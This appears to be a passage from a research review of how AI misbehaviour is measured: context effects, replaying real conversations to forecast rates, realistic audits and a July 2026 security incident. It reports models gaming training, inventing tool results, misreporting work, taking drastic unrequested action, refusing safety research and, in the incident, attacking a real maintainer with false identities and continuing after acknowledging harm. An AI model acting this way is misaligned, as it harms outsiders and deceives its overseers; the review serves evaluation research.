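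Some models also suspected that they were being tested. The team used GPT-5 to search for such suspicions in a sample of transcripts from models whose reasoning was available. It found them in 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts. The figure was 69% in one of the email scenarios but 6% in the dispute over the chip order. Goal conflicts and threats made suspicion more likely, at most doubling the odds. They could therefore affect behaviour partly by making the model believe it is in a test. The team considered estimating the effect of suspicion itself, but the data were too weak.

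A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise the measured rate of bad behaviour. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part, writing that it would not cover up misconduct. GPT-5 counted the run as unsanctioned because Claude had not passed on the security alert.

### The same prompts with and without a workplace

Every run in that experiment took place in a simulated workplace. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) compared runs in simulated public services with runs in a nearly empty folder. Its four sets of files covered a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a town's waterway monitoring. The files changed only if the agent changed them. The agents received either one of three open-ended system prompts, such as "Do what you want.", or an explicit task to write a short summary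 of the files.

Under the open-ended prompts, the agents produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs with workplace files and 16.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The figures for individual models were much less alike:

| Model | Nearly empty folder | Workplace files |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
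| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Six other models | 0.0–1.3% | 0.0–4.4% |

The average hardly moved because some models produced more and others less. The models ranked in largely the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.79. When the researchers repeated one prompt in one of the scenarios, the two sets of runs correlated at 0.85, so 0.79 is close to what rerunning alone might give.

This gives limited support to a weaker form of the prompt-only view, in which a test without context shows which models do more of something but not how much they do. The three most productive models account for most of the correlation, which is only about 0.2 among the other seven. In the empty folder, Qwen2.5-7B looked just like models that almost never produce anything.

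Repeating the runs also casts doubt on some of the individual changes. Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 53% of its runs in the budget scenario under "Do what you want.", and in 100% when the researchers repeated the same 15 runs. Its 15-point drop in the table could therefore have a cause other than the workplace. Kozachek and Srivastava shuffled runs between the two settings to estimate the changes chance would produce, and the observed changes were larger. But shuffling cannot rule out that something else changed between batches of runs.

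The results were different for other behaviours. The ranking of models by how often they read the available records correlated at only 0.19 between the two settings. This is unsurprising because the nearly empty folder had only two files besides the introductory ones, compared with nine to eleven in the workplaces. Attempts to test the limits of the system fell by 60% when there were workplace files, from 0.87 to 0.34 steps per run. But in a smaller check without workplace files, rewording the prompt almost eliminated these attempts in one model.

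The effect of context also depended on the prompt. Agents given the explicit task finished it in 83.7% of runs with workplace files and 64.8% of runs without them, a gap of about 19 points. With the open-ended prompts, the gap was less than three points.

The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant to advise applicants. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records or were empty boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 contradicted the records in 13.3% of its open-ended runs. The productivity ranking carried over fairly well, but it was of little use for this decision, which depended on errors that only a test with records can detect.

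### Other crossed designs

Testing every combination of two features helps separate their effects when they usually occur together. A model usually sends data to another AI agent in a structured format such as JSON, so a difference between what it reveals to agents and to people could come from the recipient or from the format. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) tests each combination of recipient (a person or an agent) and format (plain text or JSON), while keeping the privacy policy and the personal data the same. It reports that models leak more personal data to agents than to people.

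*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) uses the same design and adds a noise floor. A model manages a hospital and decides whether to send emergency supplies to another hospital, whose manager faces the same choice. Each hospital does better by keeping its supplies, but both do better if both send them than if both keep them. The experiment crosses two versions of this world with five kinds of context and four wordings, and runs each of the 40 combinations ten times on each of two GPT-5.6 models. Variation across the four wordings gives the noise floor, and one of the five kinds of context is neutral padding, which controls for added length.

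A regression can also include the interactions that Järviniemi and colleagues mostly left out. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) varies the objective in the system prompt (S) and four features of an attack (D₁ to D₄), codes each as −1 or +1, and fits

log odds = β₀ + β_S × S + Σ β_k × D_k + Σ β_Sk × S × D_k

The last sum contains the interactions. If β_k is 0.5 and β_Sk is 0.3 for one feature, switching that feature on multiplies the odds by exp(2 × 0.8), or about 5, under one objective and by exp(2 × 0.2), or about 1.5, under the other. Without the interaction term, the regression would give a single figure between these two, which would hide the fact that the attack works mainly under one system prompt.

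Whether added context helps or hurts can depend on the task. *When Context Hurts* (2026) tested teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents on ten design tasks under seven context conditions, with 20 runs of each combination. Added context improved results on tasks the paper calls convergent and worsened them on others.

Two further studies tested every model in every setting. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), six models and a group of people moved characters and objects between rooms to give a character a particular belief. The same 120 goals appeared in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. The models' odds of success were 1.29 times as high in the hotel as in the government building, and 0.73 times as high at the wedding. A model that succeeded half the time in the government building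 would therefore succeed 56% of the time in the hotel and 42% of the time at the wedding.

Slater and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to the setting than people are. GPT-5's success rate had a variance of 0.0022 across the five settings, compared with 0.0001 for people. But each setting had only one attempt at each of 120 tasks. With that many attempts and a success rate of about 80%, chance alone could produce a variance of up to 0.0013. The human variance is lower than chance would usually produce, so luck probably made people look more consistent than they are. The regression also had no interaction term between model and setting, so it does not test whether the setting changes which model does best.

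Trhlik and colleagues estimated the interaction between model and writing task in a side experiment to their work on writing tasks. Nine models wrote 22,500 texts on 100 topics, either as plain text or in one of the four formats from the main experiment, and software scored each text for six emotions and five personality traits. On average, 40% of the variance in the mean scores came from the model, 40% from the writing task and 20% from the interaction. Agreement between the five rankings of the models, one for each writing task, averaged 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise.

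The typical score behind these rankings was only 0.3 percentage points away from that of a reference text by another model. Small shifts are enough to reorder models that score this closely. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such rankings are noisier than they look, not that the models behave very differently from one context to the next.

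## Replays of real conversations to predict behaviour after release

Researchers invented the contexts in the simulated offices and public services, so we can't use their results to estimate how often such contexts occur in real use. A company that already runs a chatbot can take contexts from its own records instead. It can give a new model the conversations users had with the old one and see how the new model replies.

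In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call deployment simulation, at OpenAI on the GPT-5 models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since used the method before a release, replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the conversation prefix) and delete the rest.
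2. Have the new model, X, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another language model grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies from X in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues write the forecast for misbehaviour c as r_c(X→Y), where X wrote the new replies and Y's users supplied the prefixes. Written out, it is

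r_c(X→Y) = Σ D_Y(h) × P(X's reply to h shows c)

where the sum runs over all prefixes h, and D_Y(h) is how often h occurs among Y's conversations. This is the weighted average Σ w(e) × p(y | q, e) again, with the user's last message as q and the rest of the prefix as part of e. Random sampling gives each context its proper weight, so nobody has to list the contexts or guess how common they are.

The forecast is still an average, so it does not show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few conversations.

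### Tests on 1.3 million conversations

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task. They made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

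Two simpler methods served as baselines for comparison. The first, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, uses real prompts that had led models to misbehave, and it covers nine kinds of disallowed content. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in how often the nine kinds of disallowed content occurred. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

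The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the Challenging Prompts. That test therefore predicted no change three times, and the team counted each prediction as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

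Both methods start from real prompts, so the simulation's advantage suggests that sampling prompts at random is better than picking hard ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrounding context.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
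|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, copying GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5. Copying does almost as well as the simulation on the correlation between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The simulation's correlation was 0.91 across the three releases, but for GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying. Common misbehaviours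 tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome.

The planned statistical test also found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the real rate had changed at least 1.5-fold. But nobody can identify those cases before a release, and selecting them afterwards favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in them.

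Even so, the simulation can predict changes, which copying old rates cannot do. It correctly forecast that invented tool results would roughly triple. A developer might reasonably accept some extra error elsewhere to get advance warning of such a change.

The test's history is another reason for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered new ones after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. They report all three stages, and the simulation did not significantly beat the old rates in any of them. In the final, corrected analysis, it beat the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections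 after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking is a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. An automated search of replays would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

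A forecast can go wrong because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the replay environment differs from the real service. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives r(5.4→5.4), which should match the real rate, r(5.4), if the replay environment is faithful. The full error is then a product:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

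Only the source of the conversations changes in the first bracket, and only the environment changes in the second. The model is the same in both.

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gives 15. The replay environment lowers the forecast by a factor of 4, and using GPT-5.2's conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. The errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is about 2.7 times too low.

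In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 (21 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or file read may return something different when the model repeats it later.

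These results partly support both views. The small error from changed conversations fits the milder prompt-only claim that the effects of context average out over representative use. Conversations with GPT-5.2 were a fairly good substitute for conversations with GPT-5.4, even though they came from an earlier period and contained another model's replies. But every replay kept the earlier conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the users' last messages alone would have predicted behaviour.

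The large error from the environment fits the full-context view better, because the same model, continuing the same kind of conversation, misbehaved at a very different rate when the system around it changed. However, the decomposition doesn't separate tool definitions and results, which are part of the surrounding context, from sampling settings and other features of the serving software.

Rates also changed while a single model was in use. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more between weeks of one deployment than between one model and the next, though the opposite was true for the misbehaviours that varied most. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods. If the new system prompts caused the variation, a single rate for "GPT-5.2" hides an effect of the surrounding context.

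Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from seven weeks, or fewer than 30,000 a week. A misbehaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a typical week, so its measured rate could easily double or halve by chance. The team suggests taking prefixes from the most recent weeks, which seems sensible however much of the variation is chance.

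### Whether a replay looks like a test

A replayed conversation contains a real user's words, so it should have few of the signs that give tests away. To check this, the researchers gave complete GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about being tested for alignment and, more broadly, about oversight. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

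| Source of the transcript | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about being tested for alignment | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

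GPT-5.2 recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each standard test as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

This is strong evidence that replays avoid the usual giveaways, but it covers only the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 wrote both the earlier replies and the new ones. In a forecast, the new model continues a conversation that another model began, and the change of style could itself be a giveaway.

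Li and colleagues' experiment shows how long such traces last, using transcripts from six models made by three companies. The original writer's identity explained about 11% of the variance in how test-like a transcript looked to the judges. That share was still 11.3% after a judge model rewrote the last message, and 9.9% after it rewrote the last nine.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the first reply. When the judge wrote that reply itself, the share of variance linked to the original model fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. Most of the difference therefore came from how the models write, and a smaller part from the tasks users gave them.

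The finding matters less for OpenAI's forecasts, because successive models from one company probably write more alike than models from three companies. Li and colleagues also measured how test-like a transcript looked, but not whether the new model behaved differently because of it. The leftover style is a more serious concern for outsiders who replay one company's transcripts with another company's model.

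### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may call hundreds of tools, and the replay has to supply a result for each call. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted files or leaked data. Another language model can simulate each tool's result instead.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

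- the original session, so that a repeated command could get its original result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of the same session, in random order, and asked which was real. The realism win rate, here the share of pairs in which the judge picked the simulated ending, was 11.6% without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it. The rate would be 50% if the judge could not tell the endings apart.

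The judge could spot poor simulations, since it caught 88.4% of those made without help. But the researchers had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different model or a human expert might still notice flaws that it misses.

A more useful check is whether the model behaves the same way with simulated tools. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with them, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but the sessions came only from employee traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The original session also becomes less helpful to the simulator as the new model departs from it, so the simulation may be least accurate when a new model does something new.

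### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting forecasts with real rates after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

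*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original conversations took place years before the behaviour appeared. A replay can therefore reveal a new model's fault even when the old transcripts contain no example of it.

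The forecasts are rough, and a range that covers 95% of them has to extend about 11-fold in either direction. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Old chats are therefore tolerable for forecasting behaviour that depends mainly on ordinary conversation, but poor for forecasting behaviour that depends on tools and long tasks.

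Another obstacle for outsiders is that they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned actions rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for one of these actions, hiding uncertainty, roughly tripled, presumably because a grader has to know that the model was unsure.

Because WildChat is public, anyone can also use it to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated audits, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This agreement is surprising because Petri's invented scenarios test for much more serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may partly be measuring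 common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. If so, neither ranking is good evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

### One reply, common faults and private data

A replay normally regenerates only one reply. The real user never sees it, so the replay can't show how they would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result may hold for the ChatGPT conversations they studied but not for agents that work for hours and write much of their own context. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI wrote that evaluations should match the length of the tasks a model carries out in deployment.

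Simulating the user as well allows longer tests but makes them less realistic. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) had language models play customers of the bank Nubank, responding to each reply from its support agent. Far more of the simulated customers wrote at least 200 words (14.9%, compared with 0.1% of real customers). The agent's failure scores in simulation still had a correlation of 0.74 with those from real conversations, but the comparison covered only four versions of the agent, so a correlation that high could easily be luck. Nubank uses the simulations to choose which versions to test on real customers.

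Replays also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in N replies, the chance of seeing none in n replies is about exp(−n/N). A simulation of 1 million replies therefore has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations can reveal rarer failures, but tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour are still necessary for those that are very rare and very harmful.

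Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A failure with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and concluded that none was more common than 1 in 35,000. This conclusion depends on the search never missing a pattern with ten or more cases. The main evidence for this assumption is that the search would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

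The same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome, so if it consistently misses a subtle kind of lie, the two rates could match and both be far too low.

Finally, the private data cover only some of the people who use OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT forecasts used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use them to improve its models, and left out business accounts, developers using the API, and any conversation with an attached file. In these excluded settings, a company's instructions, documents and software are likely to fill much of the context window. The finding that conversations with one model can stand in for conversations with the next therefore comes mostly from chats with relatively little other context.

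## Realistic simulations and the replay of a real incident

Real conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something seriously harmful, so replaying them reveals little about what it would do if it had that chance. Evaluators therefore have to invent such situations, but a model may behave differently if it notices that a situation is invented. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making simulations harder to distinguish from real use. They can also replay a real incident from July 2026, in which models in a security test acted against real people, and change parts of the context.

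### How an automated audit works

In an automated audit, one language model (the auditor) tests another (the target). With Petri, the evaluator gives the auditor a short description of what to test, called a seed instruction. The auditor then writes the target's system prompt, invents its tools, plays the user, and makes up a result each time the target calls a tool. The auditor therefore writes both the prompt and nearly everything else in the target's context window, apart from the target's own output. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for many kinds of misbehaviour.

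Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured how artificial audit transcripts look to the target model. They showed it one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. For standard Petri audits, the realism win rate, here the share of comparisons in which the model picked the audit, ranged from 1% to 14% across models. This test probably overstates how much a model notices during an audit, when it has no real transcript for comparison.

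### An odd task or an odd environment

A simulation can look artificial because of the model's task or its environment. A request to weaken a safety system would look suspicious even in a perfect copy of a company's software. A request to fix a bug is ordinary, but invented files that contradict one another could still reveal that the environment is simulated.

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separates these two causes in a case study of three Claude models. AISI built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, then used it to run tasks taken from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Because these tasks were real, only the environment could reveal that a run was simulated, and the models could not reliably distinguish the simulated runs from the real ones. They could still distinguish AISI's alignment tests from ordinary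 use, which suggests that they recognized the tests by their tasks.

The tests gave the models opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. Since the models could recognise the tests when asked, the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence than the realistic environment might suggest.

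A later experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues had less encouraging results for simulated environments. They took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each simulation with the original session. Even when the simulations used the better of two methods for improving realism, the models picked them as more realistic less than 20% of the time. The models were newer than those in AISI's study and the simulator was different, so either change could explain the gap between the results.

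### Making the simulation more convincing

The first of these methods, critique refinement, uses the target's own judgments of what looks real. In the main version, the auditor drafts four candidates for its next action. A copy of the target criticises each draft, and the auditor revises it. Another copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining candidates compete in a knockout tournament. The audit continues with the winner, which is the only candidate the target under test sees.

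The second method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness, the software that normally surrounds a coding agent. It intercepts the messages between the harness and the model, so the auditor can invent events while the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders remain genuine. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. The table shows realism win rates for critique refinement on 149 scenarios and for the real harness on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half:

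| Target model | Standard audit | Critique refinement | Standard coding audit | Real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the harness experiment, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the harness with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding scenarios, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. All these rates are far below 50%, so the models could still usually pick out the audit.

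Copies of the target both guided the revisions and judged the results. That would normally be a reason to distrust the improvement, but here it is partly the aim, because the audit has to seem realistic to the target. The method may still remove the signs of testing that a model can name when asked and leave others that affect its behaviour. Critique refinement also reduced mentions of testing, while the real harness alone did not.

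### Staying with the intended test

An auditor can make a scenario more realistic by removing the situation it was meant to test. Most office days contain no opportunity for sabotage, so a typical day would be useless as a sabotage test. In some refined audits of GPT-5.5, the model did routine work until the 30-turn limit without ever reaching the test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had judge models score, from 0 to 1, how closely each audit followed its seed instruction. For GPT-5.5, critique refinement lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.73. The other models' scores fell less. In a small follow-up with more rounds of revision, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the score recovered only when Opus wrote the critiques. Opus mentioned the specific goal of the test in about 49% of its critiques, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

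Drift does not explain all of the gain in realism, because win rates also rose in scenarios where the refined audit followed its instruction about as well as the standard one. When the team used a similar budget for longer audits with several attempts, the worst attempt showed more misbehaviour than the refined audit but looked much less realistic. More attempts are probably better for finding out whether a model can be provoked, while refinement is more useful if the concern is that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

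### Realism changed which misbehaviour appeared

It would be natural to expect every model to misbehave more once a test looks less like a test. Overall scores for concerning behaviour did rise for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they fell for GPT-5.5. The models also changed in different ways. The table counts audits, out of nearly 150 for each model and method, in which the misbehaviour scored at least 5 out of 10:

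| Model and misbehaviour | Standard audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6: going along with harm that looks legitimate | 4 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8: misreporting its work and similar faults in long tasks | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5: taking drastic action that nobody requested | 13 | 5 |

In one scenario, the target was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The standard audit made this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every request. The refined audit used a system prompt that resembled ordinary shop software and a user who wrote like a normal customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them, then stopped one turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in the refined version too.

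Another scenario put the target in charge of environmental monitoring at a power station. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 found that managers were hiding excess emissions and disobeyed orders by alerting the regulator. In its refined audit, no emissions limit had been broken and a manager was available, so GPT-5.5 raised the matter internally. Opus 4.8's new failures came mainly from longer and more detailed tasks. For instance, it told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, though it had no email tool.

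These shifts can change a comparison between models. On a subset of 50 scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar scores for concerning behaviour in the standard audits, 0.25 and 0.23. With refinement, Sonnet's score rose to 0.35 while GPT-5.5's fell.

Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that awareness of being tested may have hidden misbehaviour in some models. Their experiment cannot establish this, because refinement made the harmful requests less direct, reduced the pressure on the target and lengthened the audits. In this report's terms, it changed both q and e. Each model's criticism also shaped its own audits, so the models faced different scenarios. In the refined power-station audit for Sonnet 4.6, for example, the managers were unreachable, and Sonnet did alert the regulator.

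The real harness gives a somewhat cleaner comparison because it mainly changes the environment. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for concerning behaviour from 0.31 to 0.41 and had smaller effects in both directions on the other models. With 24 scenarios, these differences are only suggestive.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an AISI security exercise affected people outside it. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found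 no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but some agents acted this way even when their instructions were enough to solve the task as intended.

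Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so the general conditions did not make the behaviour inevitable. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour severe and did not treat the setting as an excuse.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. A mistake like this would be easier to understand in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. AISI's system prompt, by contrast, described a competition and contained no statement that everything within reach was simulated.

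### Replaying it with the target stated to be real

If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. AISI (2026) introduced its test of this idea in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full account is by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. (Järviniemi was also the first author of *Propensity Inference*.)

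When an agent's history grows too long, its software replaces the history with a summary. For the replay, the researchers produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and then made up to 16 further edits, which indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was live. Starting from each version, the model either continued the task for up to 50 turns or answered questions about the situation. Another model supplied the tool results, and nothing reached the internet.

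After about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits, and the rate of continuing did not fall as the researchers added more edits. With 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, but a large drop would have been obvious.

A direct order had a much greater effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The 16 edits had already stated that the maintainer was out of scope and that an attack would affect real people, so the new section added little information beyond the order. Three violations of an explicit ban are still alarming. But the ban was in the summary, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would more often appear in the system prompt or the user's message.

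Given the same history, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 also often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking a model about harm is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour, even when everything before the question is the same.

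### Rival readings of the replay

Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects.

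All the invalid arguments supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so a model that got the answer wrong had to argue for a simulation. A fairer test would include simulated targets, to see whether the model made equally bad arguments that they were real.

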